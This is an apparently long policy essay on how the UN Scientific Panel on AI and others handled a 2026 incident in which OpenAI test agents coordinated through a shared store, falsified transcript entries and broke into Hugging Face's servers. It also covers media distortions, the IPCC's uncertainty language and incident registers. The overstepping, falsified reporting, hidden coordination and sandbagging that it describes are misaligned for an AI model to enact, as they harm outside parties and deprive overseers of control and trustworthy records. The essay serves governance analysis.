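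The press release is more dramatic in places. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Bengio says that the conditions for loss of control came together in "a real system, not a laboratory". Hugging Face's servers were real, but the agents were taking a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. The release also gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, which an official who quotes only its most striking sentence would leave out.

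### Objections to the brief

Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN Panel began with this case and why it treated it as a problem of AI agents. They see the breach as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct, and fear that talk of a new kind of risk distracts from the company that built and ran the system. OpenAI's timeline partly supports them, since people decided to let the test continue on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July. The UN Panel also had a practical reason to choose this breach, because few AI incidents have left so much published evidence. But relying on published evidence lets companies influence which risks the UN Panel can study in depth. People turned down by a biased credit-scoring system, for example, will probably never have 1,300 transcripts to give the panel.

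They also object to the brief's language. The brief says that words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for "observable, goal-directed behavior" and "do not imply humanlike minds or subjective experience". Tucker and colleagues argue that it does not follow this definition when it compares agents' reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in psychology and describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. In their view, an agent's written reasoning shows only what text is plausible given its training and the situation, so nobody should read intentions into it.

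The criticism is strongest where the brief infers motives from what the agents wrote. METR's records show that agents ran experiments that could end their own chances of passing the test. The word "willingly" adds a claim about their inner life that no one needs to prevent a repetition. But what the agents wrote is still useful evidence, because it affected what they did, and investigators can trace that effect without deciding whether the agents have minds. For example, one agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent appears to have dropped the idea.

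Tucker and colleagues also write that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do, because it had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. This describes the impossible tasks well but understates the instructions. OpenAI had told the agents to use only one specified weakness in the target, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

Tucker and colleagues' last objection to the brief's content is that it favours technical remedies over legal liability. The brief calls civil liability "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible". It then raises difficult questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues think liability for corporate misconduct is already enough reason to act, without contested claims about catastrophe.

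Some of the difficult questions look easier in this case. Both companies' records point to OpenAI's agents as the source of the breach, and a court could ask whether a careful company would have resumed the tests. It would not have to settle whether a model can have goals. But a court normally acts after the harm, and another developer would not learn how to isolate its agents from a judgment against OpenAI. The UN Panel's mandate kept it from recommending either remedy, but it could have discussed liability at greater length.

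OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also uses the language that Tucker and colleagues distrust, describing the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Such wording can draw attention away from the people who ran the test, though OpenAI's technical report also lists the company's security failures in detail.

### What one case can prove

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. In this one, agents in separate runs found one another and attacked an outside company without an order from any human. A case can also establish the order of events. Here the first alarms came before the break-in, so OpenAI had opportunities to prevent it. And a case can show which safeguards failed. Here they included the sandbox, the shared store and the procedure for deciding when to stop a test.

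One incident cannot show how often similar incidents happen. OpenAI calls the breach the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", while Bengio says it is not an isolated observation of misaligned goals. Neither gives a rate. OpenAI's own report is evidence against "rare", because agents had improvised a message board in May during unrelated tasks. That month, agents also used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which they had found online, to create a repository and run a small application on the company's site. This was much less serious than the July break-in, but it was still unauthorised use of an outside company's service.

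A general cause is also hard to establish, because several possible causes were present at once. The agents had impossible tasks, persistent training, a lot of time, a shared store and reduced safeguards. Comparisons within the case can help separate these causes. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved, which is good evidence that impossible tasks led agents to use the board.

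In preliminary tests that OpenAI ran after the breach, attacks on off-limits systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and harness of its public products instead of its simpler research set-up. A model's instructions and harness can therefore greatly change how it behaves. But both findings come from hacking tests, and a bank could not conclude from them that its customer-service agent is safe as long as every task has a solution. Researchers would need other kinds of cases to show that, including many in which agents faced an impossible task and gave up. Incident databases rarely include such cases, because nothing went wrong.

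Claims about prevention need similar caution. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI strengthened that monitoring after the incident, so it ought to detect the same activity. A breach that the system's designers had not studied would be a better test.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went further than the joint report, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was "a major warning shot". She may be right, but this is a judgement about future agents, which records of July 2026 cannot confirm.

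### How aviation investigates accidents

The brief names aviation among the fields that governments could learn from. Under international rules (Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention), the country where a crash happened normally investigates it. The countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives, and any country with relevant information must supply it on request. The only purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents.

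In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records and take charge of wreckage and flight recorders. It relies on manufacturers' engineers for technical knowledge, much as METR relied on OpenAI's researchers. But the NTSB decides which questions to ask, and a manufacturer cannot remove its conclusions.

Investigators with such powers could have asked OpenAI why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June, who could have overruled them, and what the people who approved the restart on 7 July knew. They could also have examined the training records and the events of 19 July, and they would not have had to worry about whether the next company would invite them.

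If the same rules covered AI agents, Australia would lead the inquiry into the Medicare breach and could ask the United States for OpenAI's records. The request would work only if American law let officials obtain the records from the company.

Aviation also separates safety investigations from blame. American law bars the NTSB's conclusions from evidence in lawsuits for damages, so engineers can explain a mistake without the resulting conclusions being used against their employer in those suits. Victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. Governments could therefore adopt both the liability that Tucker and colleagues want and investigations whose only aim is prevention. The separation is imperfect, since prosecutors in some countries open criminal cases before the safety investigation ends.

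Other parts of the aviation model would need changes. Regulators require airliners to carry recorders that can survive a crash, but OpenAI's agents falsified some entries in their own transcripts, and system resets erased parts of others. A law would have to require developers to store these records where agents cannot access them, and to keep them long enough for an investigation. Aviation authorities also know roughly how many flights take place, whereas OpenAI withheld the number of its test runs.

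Investigations can take too long even in aviation. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators published a preliminary report within a month. A second aircraft of the same type crashed in Ethiopia the following March, before they had finished the final report. AI developers can replace a model in less time than that. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation of an AI incident, including its root causes, to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. Such an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach could have warned other developers within days to check whether their agents were leaving each other messages.

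## Turning results into language governments can use

Ministers usually read a paragraph that an adviser has taken from a summary or a newspaper, rather than the original test report or investigation. Several people may have reworded a finding before anybody acts on it, and any of them can drop a condition on which the decision depends.

### How the length of software tasks became complexity

METR found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report* that, according to one study, the length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can accomplish doubles every four to seven months. The panel kept the measure and the field and attributed the finding to a single study, but it left out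 the 50% success rate, and "can accomplish" suggests a much higher one.

The summary's doubling time of "four to seven months" probably combines a slower period with a faster one, because a chart later in the UN Panel's report gives 6.6 months for the earlier years and 4.6 months since October 2024. Most readers would take the range as the uncertainty in a single estimate. The difference matters for planning. A model's horizon has to double a little over four times to get from two-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, which would take about 17 months at the faster rate in the summary and 30 months at the slower one.

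In the caption to the same chart, the UN Panel wrote that METR measures the "complexity" of tasks. Reuters used the same word in its report on the launch, which The Straits Times published as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Reuters wrote that AI's "task complexity" was doubling every four to seven months, left out "software" and "one study", and changed the UN Panel's "human programmers" to "humans". Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* also referred to complexity and replaced the range with "every few months".

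How long a task takes is different from how complex it is. A clerk may need a day to copy 500 addresses, which is simple work, while a doctor may recognise a rare disease within a minute. Another laboratory can check METR's hours by timing people again, but it can't check a claim reworded in terms of complexity, because nobody has defined what twice the complexity would be.

How much these omissions matter depends on the decision. A labour ministry most needs the word "software", because without it the ministry might expect AI to take over nursing or building work at the same speed. A hospital most needs the success rate. A cybersecurity agency loses less, since it is concerned with software and an attacker can try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, a second one would raise the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent. In METR's tests, however, models often succeeded every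 time or failed every time at a given task, so trying again would help less.

Journalists can keep the important conditions without writing more. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* said the same research showed that the duration of "certain software engineering tasks" was doubling every seven months.

### Warnings that became stronger

Bengio told reporters at the launch that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This means that such harm cannot be ruled out, not that it is predicted. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, wrongly presented science as what AI could harm, although the newspaper's title for the same article on social media was accurate.

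UN officials also used stronger language than the UN Panel. In the UN's launch press release, the technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill called the realities in the report "independently verified", but the panel's members had only reviewed existing research. UN News wrote in *AI explained* that the window for effective global governance may not stay open, whereas the panel wrote only that it "remains open". This change is less serious, because the panel warns elsewhere in the report that evidence may arrive too late.

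In September, the press release for the UN Panel's first thematic brief described the "traditional model of safeguarding" as unravelling. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* opened by reporting that "current firewalls" were unravelling. A firewall is one kind of network protection, so an official could conclude that the answer was to buy a better one. The UN Panel also said in the release that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control", but dpa-AFX omitted this sentence.

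According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Bengio, a member of the panel, said that people should distinguish what scientists know from what can only be "plausibly extrapolated". Joelle Barral, another member, who works at Google DeepMind, said that investing in fear was not very helpful. An adviser can apply Bengio's distinction to every sentence of a briefing. For example, it is known that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the claim that more capable agents might escape human control altogether is an extrapolation.

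Wording can also influence whom investigators question. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are examining the Hugging Face breach. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling agents "misaligned" or "rogue" can hinder such inquiries by drawing attention to the model's behaviour and away from the test's design and the managers' decisions. The statement "OpenAI resumed its tests after agents had gained administrator rights" is more precise than "A rogue agent escaped", which identifies nobody for a senator to summon. It also directs the senator to the people who approved the restart.

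### The IPCC's words for uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reduces such misunderstandings with calibrated language, a fixed set of defined terms for degrees of confidence or likelihood. Under its 2010 guidance, authors first judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then judge whether agreement is low, medium or high.

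The two judgements form a grid of nine cells, which authors use to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is highest where evidence is robust and agreement is high, but the grid does not determine the level, and authors have to explain their choice.

An adviser applying the grid to METR's trend might have high confidence that models are quickly getting better at software tasks, because other indices also show rapid progress. The adviser might have only medium confidence in the doubling time, because the main evidence for it comes from METR's own tasks. There are many studies of AI's overall effect on jobs but little agreement among them, so confidence in any single forecast would be low.

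For the probability of an event or outcome, the IPCC has a second set of words.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence in a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the outcome. Anyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An expert might consider a severe loss of control over AI unlikely but have low confidence in this judgement because there is little evidence. The IPCC's authors normally state a likelihood only when they have enough evidence to support one. By that standard, the UN Panel was right not to put a probability on severe loss of control in its brief.

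### How readers understood the words

In an experiment published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities that words such as "very likely" were meant to convey. The estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC's definitions, even among volunteers who could look up the definitions. A minister who reads "very likely" as 70 per cent expects the event not to happen three times in ten, when the IPCC means at most once in ten.

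Printing the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' estimates closer to the IPCC's meaning. In 2012 Budescu, Por and Broomell reported a similar experiment with a sample of more than 500 American adults. People's interpretations varied with their political views and their beliefs about climate change, but the numbers helped regardless of either.

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson then repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. The pattern was the same nearly everywhere. The numbers also made interpretations in different languages more similar, which is especially useful for a body that writes for all UN member states. Many readers still gave estimates outside the printed range, but printing the numbers takes almost no effort. The participants were members of the public reading about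 the climate, so officials who read about AI every day might do better.

### Confidence in the two AI reports

The UN Panel did not use a fixed scale for likelihood in its *Preliminary Report*. It wrote, for example, that the gap between AI's capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", where "may" could mean one chance in two or one in a million.

The report is much more informative on economic forecasts. The UN Panel gives estimates of AI's contribution to productivity that range from less than 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario in which economic output rises tenfold. It adds that experts disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less about whether AI will advance. A finance ministry can use this to decide which question to study next.

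Elsewhere, the lack of a scale makes it hard to tell how firmly the panel holds a view. It writes that "most instruments needed already exist" for governing AI, but later describes current instruments as "insufficient". Both could be true if the right kinds of rule exist but governments apply them poorly. The panel also contrasts a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations with almost no effect in Danish data. It plausibly treats the difference as evidence that national institutions matter, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so the gap may also reflect whom the researchers studied. Near the end, the panel writes that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about labour-market effects.

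Details also changed between the body of the report and its summary. According to the body, roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changed "roughly" to "over" and 1940 to 1945, and omitted that the figure was for the United States. The UN Panel's website offers the summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French, so many officials cannot check one against the other in their own language.

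The panel's members endorse the report's general findings by "broad consensus", which does not commit them to any particular sentence. They affirm a "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". If 38 of the 40 members supported one statement and 22 supported another, readers could not tell which had more support. The panel reports disagreements among outside researchers but does not show where its own members disagree. A short note beside a contested finding, giving the main reason for the disagreement, would help a government more than the general disclaimer.

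The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also relies mostly on ordinary words. It discusses gaps in the evidence for individual risks and states where experts disagree, for example about whether AI could escape human control. A reader looking up one risk can therefore find the doubts about it in the same place. But readers can't tell from "some experts" whether three people or half the field hold a view.

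The two reports also seem to disagree about METR's trend. According to the Irish Examiner, the International AI Safety Report expects that AI could complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 if progress continues. The UN Panel writes that tasks of days or weeks will follow "soon". Much of the gap probably comes from the success rate, which an official cannot see from the two forecasts alone. The International AI Safety Report emphasises tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and these are much shorter than tasks they complete less reliably.

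### A template for a finding

A finding is ready for policy when an official who has read nothing else on the subject can understand what it means and when to stop relying on it. It needs six parts:

- **Claim:** a sentence that could turn out to be false, naming the system and whoever ran it.
- **Scope:** the conditions under which the claim holds, and the most tempting wrong extension of it.
- **Evidence:** the number of runs or cases, and who produced them.
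- **Confidence:** a calibrated word with its number where there is one, and the reason for choosing it.
- **Date:** when the testers or analysts produced the result.
- **What would change it:** the new result that would make the writer revise the claim.

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network can serve as an example. A bad version would be:

> AI can now break into any company.

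This leaves out the model, the date and the network, and no number of simulated attacks could prove it. A better version would be:

> In tests published by AISI on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in all 12 runs. The network had strong defences but no staff watching it and no real users, and a configuration error gave the model extra access. Confidence is high that the model can usually (at least 78 per cent of the time) take over this network as AISI set it up, because no run failed. Confidence is low that it can take over a network with active defenders, because AISI did not test one. A test against human defenders, or a repeat without the error, could change this assessment.

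A minister may read only the first sentence, so it has to be accurate on its own. If a result came from a simulation, that sentence should include the word "simulated".

Incident counts need the same care. A bad version of the count that Mengesha and colleagues made in the OECD's monitor would be:

> Cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm rose almost tenfold in 2025.

The number of entries did rise that much, but most were repeats or general articles. A better version would be:

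A check of the OECD's monitor, published in 2026, found four distinct American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, one from 2024 and three from 2025. The monitor covers only cases reported in the news. Confidence in any trend is very low because there are only four cases and chatbot use has grown. By one rough estimate, it is about as likely as not (59 per cent) that use grew while harm per use fell. Developers' records of relevant conversations could change this assessment.

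If such cases were equally common in both years, four of them would still split three to one or four to none by chance about 63 per cent of the time. The better version is less striking, but a health minister who repeats it will not have to withdraw it when somebody removes the duplicates. The minister can still act, since even one such case may justify asking the company what happened.

### How much evidence to demand before acting

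Even a well-written finding may leave a government unsure whether to act. The UN Panel calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments can make important decisions about AI now, without enough scientific grounding, or wait for better evidence and risk being too late to intervene.

At the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make a more detailed case for acting now in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), arguing that very high standards of evidence lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose beginning with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report.

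Others worry more about acting on weak evidence. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, writing that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform society over decades. They warn that drastic measures, such as restricting who may build powerful models, could concentrate power and leave society less resilient. They prefer policies that work under many different assumptions, including policies that reduce uncertainty.

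The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Newsom also wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe, and a year later he signed the state's reporting law, SB 53. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Casper and his colleagues, want governments to collect more information. The two sides disagree mainly about measures that are costly or hard to reverse.

A simple calculation shows why the same evidence can justify one measure and not another. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a serious failure, *L* the damage it would cause, *e* the share of this damage that a measure would prevent, and *C* the measure's yearly cost. The measure is worth its cost if

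*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose a failure would cost a country $1 billion. A duty to keep records of AI agents would cost $5 million a year and prevent a tenth of the damage, because investigators could find the cause sooner. The duty is worth imposing if the probability of failure is above 5 per cent a year. A ban that would cost $400 million in lost benefits and prevent four fifths of the damage is worth imposing only if the probability is above 50 per cent. A government could therefore reasonably require records on evidence that would be far too weak to justify a ban.

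The formula does not settle the argument about catastrophes, because nobody knows *p* and people disagree widely about *L*. It also leaves out the value of learning. The government might learn from the first year's records that the risk is much lower or higher than expected, and could then repeal or strengthen the duty. The UN Panel notes that mistakes in governing AI "are not always reversible". This is a reason to act early against irreparable harms, but also to prefer rules with a review date.

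### Thresholds agreed in advance

Governments and developers can also decide beforehand which evidence will lead to which action. For instance, they could agree that if a model can take over a defended network in most test runs, its developer must restrict access until an outside body has checked the safeguards. They can agree on this without proof that such a model exists today. When the test results arrive, they need to discuss only whether the model has crossed the threshold.

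Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff decided to let a test continue even though supposedly separate agents were communicating. If there had been a rule to stop any such test, they would not have had to make that decision.

Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without further safeguards. The EU's AI Act sets a legal threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. dpa-AFX reported that in September 2026 Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an international institution that could, among other things, bring them together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

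Choosing between a threshold for computing power and one for capability involves a compromise. Regulators can estimate the computing power used to build a model before anyone tests it, but developers learn to build equally capable models with less, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger, but it depends on a test, and test results vary by chance and with the method. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 to over 270 hours depending on how cheating was counted, so the counting rule would have determined whether the model exceeded a 40-hour threshold.

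Suppose the rule applies to any model that takes over a test network in at least 5 of 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would fall below that threshold about 17 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 40 per cent would reach it about 37 per cent of the time. With 40 runs and a threshold of 20, these errors fall to about 7 and 13 per cent. A developer that could take the ten-run test three times and submit only the lowest score would have a 42 per cent chance of keeping the more dangerous model outside the rule. The agreement therefore has to fix the number of runs, the harness and the scoring in advance, and require developers to report every attempt.

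Repeating a test would not help if the model recognises it and deliberately does badly. To allow for this, governments could set the threshold for action below the capability level that worries them, or let evidence from incidents and inspections trigger the same action.

Companies may also change their own thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would announce and explain such a change, but the threshold would still weaken under competitive pressure. Setting the threshold in law would make it harder to change for commercial reasons, but also slower to correct if scientists had put it in the wrong place. The law therefore needs a fixed date for review and a body outside the company to carry it out.

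## What a scientific panel can and cannot add

Companies should not be the only ones to review the thresholds that restrict them. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists published an open letter calling for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models and keep a register of failures. Others want scientists to investigate incidents or warn governments of danger. The UN Panel could do some of this under its current mandate, but much of it requires information that only companies have or powers that only governments can give.

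| Role | Who proposes it | What it requires | UN Panel's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence | UN member states | Published research and time to assess it | Its main task |
| Recommending methods for tests and reports | Signatories of the October letter, for containment | Technical experts, and testers willing to use the methods | Can compare methods but not set standards |
| Pooling incident data | Signatories of the October letter | Confidential reports, secure storage, permanent staff | Can analyse public records but not demand reports |
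| Investigating incidents | Toby Walsh, one of the signatories | Company records, interviews with staff, access to models | Can only compare other people's investigations |
| Issuing alerts | The UN Panel itself; in the EU, the AI Act | Early information and an authority that can act on it | Can publish warnings but has no formal alert |

### Summarising evidence

During the negotiations over the UN Panel, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the panel would not do new research. The final resolution doesn't include one, but it has much the same effect because it describes the panel's work as assessing existing research.

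Countries that cannot test models probably gain most from a scientific panel's summaries. A British ministry can ask the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested some models before their release. A ministry without such an institute may have only the developer's claims, but it receives the UN Panel's report on the same day as the British ministry. According to Newsday, Guterres said the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) makes a similar case and cites a UN count of 118 countries that have not taken part in any influential international process on AI governance.

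These countries are also the least covered by existing research, so a summary may mainly show them which tests nobody has run. Those gaps are at least a good reason to fund the tests.

Critics object that a summary is less neutral than it looks. McNeil argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity always involves political assumptions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, who later criticised the panel's brief, raised a related problem in July. Their paper, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), points out that the panel warns against developers testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.

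The panel will often have to use this evidence because there is no other. But it could state beside each important finding who produced the result, who paid for it and whether anyone else has repeated it. A finance ministry could then see that a benchmark score came from the company selling the model.

### Recommending common methods

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also describes its work as policy-relevant but not prescriptive, yet its experts write detailed methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions. Countries in the Paris Agreement must use these methods because governments made them compulsory. The UN Panel could similarly list what every test report or incident report needs to contain and let governments decide whether to make the list compulsory.

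The panel's mandate is narrower than the IPCC's in this respect. The UN General Assembly has not asked it to write methods, and the panel says it will not set standards, so its members would have to present such a list as a scientific finding about what makes results comparable. They have begun to move in this direction. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu called for assurance that covers both an AI model and the system around it.

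The institute network should design the tests, because people who run tests every week are likely to write better methods than the UN Panel's 40 experts, who, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, meet mainly online. The Panel could examine whether the tests work in countries outside the network, for instance whether a university with two computers could repeat them. It could also concentrate on what changes slowly. A set of hacking puzzles may be out of date within a year, but readers will still need to know which version of the model was tested and how many times the test was run.

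### Pooling incident data

Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed the October letter. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) counted 406 signatures the day after publication, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463 from 34 countries.

The signatories asked organisations that develop, use or test models capable of cyberattacks to strengthen containment immediately and, at first, to keep these models off outside networks. They asked governments and experts to set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving the models internet access and to record containment failures. They also asked that organisations be required to report such failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. The letter itself cannot oblige any company to report.

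One reason for such a register, given on the UN Panel's web page about its brief, is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Suppose the same fault in a testing tool causes 12 incidents a year, spread at random over ten countries. Any one country would have only about an 11 per cent chance of seeing three or more, while a complete register would contain all 12. The UN Panel could analyse the register once it was public, but it has no right to collect confidential reports.

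Several people with influence over AI policy think existing arrangements are enough or see the incidents differently. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said four days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The Act has legal force, which the proposed body would lack at first, but it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, in which an unreleased model entered a server outside the EU.

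National institutes already have the staff and experience to test models, but a single foreign government can cut off an institute's access. The Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving AISI early access to their models, and lifted the block two days before the letter. An international body would also need American consent, so it would not solve this problem by itself.

The White House accord leaves the work mainly to the companies and has no formal means of enforcement. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity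 practices". If LeCun is right, engineers at other companies would benefit from knowing exactly what went wrong, so his view is not a reason to oppose a register.

A more serious objection is that a list of containment failures could help attackers, and that companies might report less if they expected publicity. The body could wait for repairs before publishing, as with other security flaws, and the letter's wording allows this. It would still have to protect the unpublished reports well, since hackers would be eager to get them.

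### Investigating incidents

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out that METR's review of the Hugging Face breach was not meant to establish all the root causes. Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales's AI institute, wants an international body to oversee incidents the way aviation experts study crashes, so that the whole industry can learn from them. He said countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

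The UN Panel has no right to see a company's records, question its staff or test its models. Its members may consult outside experts informally, so they could ask OpenAI's engineers questions, but OpenAI would not have to answer. After the brief appeared, Guterres encouraged experts from developers and safety institutes to engage further, dpa-AFX reported, but this would also be voluntary.

Governments are unlikely to let foreign investigators demand secrets from their most valuable companies. National authorities could investigate instead and publish their findings for an international panel to compare. Within its mandate, the UN Panel could also list the questions that published accounts of an incident leave unanswered, such as who approved the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July. A legislator with the power to summon witnesses could then ask those questions.

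### Issuing alerts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls itself an "early-warning system" in its *FAQ*. Its first thematic brief appeared 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, when both companies and METR had published their accounts. To issue an alert about something still in progress, the panel would need information much earlier.

The EU has given its own scientific panel a formal way to raise the alarm. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the European Commission selects the panel's members, who must be independent of all AI providers. Article 90 lets them send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect one of two things:

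- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level
- a model meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk.

The experts must describe the facts and give their reasons, but they don't need proof. The alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but the Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, if necessary with access to its source code. It can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The experts can also ask the Commission to obtain information they need for their work.

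It is unclear whether the EU's experts have ever sent an alert. The Act does not require anyone to publish alerts, so the experts could have sent one without any public announcement.

Suppose a researcher hears that a new model attacks outside computers during tests. The EU's experts could ask the Commission to request the test records. They could then send an alert, which might lead to an evaluation. The UN Panel's members could write to the developer and publish a brief based on public information. They could also mention the matter at one of their meetings with the General Assembly, held at most twice a year, but no authority would have to respond to any of these steps.

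A UN warning might therefore tell experts nothing new, and a false alarm could damage the reputations of both the company and the panel. But many governments have nobody who can judge which of the week's reports about AI deserve attention. An assessment released within a few days, dated and clearly marked as provisional, would help them even if every fact in it were already public. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed something similar, with working groups releasing special reports as preliminary drafts.

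### What made other panels influential

*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, examines why governments used some scientific assessments and ignored others. Assessments had more influence when users found them relevant to a decision, scientifically credible and fair to different views and interests. Regular contact between scientists and users often mattered more than the final report. Frank Biermann's chapter on India attributes distrust of early climate assessments partly to how few of the experts came from developing countries. The UN Panel has members from all five UN regions, so it starts in a better position to earn trust.

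Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This makes it hard for their governments to dismiss the findings, but it also lets delegates remove what they dislike. In 2014 they deleted figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, although the full report kept the data. The political scientist Peter Haas has argued that scientists have more influence when they reach a consensus independently of governments. The UN Panel follows Haas's model more closely, which saves time but gives governments less reason to defend its conclusions.

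The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, has separate panels for science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives much of the credit for the treaty's rapid tightening to the technology experts. Many of them worked for companies that used the harmful chemicals, and they took part because the discussions helped solve their employers' problems. In 1989 they concluded that industry could replace nearly all uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000. Governments had previously agreed only to halve CFC production, but in 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000.

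The biodiversity panel IPBES, which normally takes about three years to complete an assessment, published one on pollinators in 2016. Later that year, more than a dozen countries formed a coalition to protect pollinators. The report was not the only cause, since people had been worried about bees for years. Nor was a report the only cause of government action on ozone, because the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 also put governments under pressure.

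AI changes much faster than the physics of the climate, so the UN Panel has less time for review and needs to correct its reports openly and often.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle, because outsiders have no independent way to measure what happens inside a developer's test environment. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the air without a company's permission. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen unexpectedly, and air measurements later helped trace much of the increase to eastern China.

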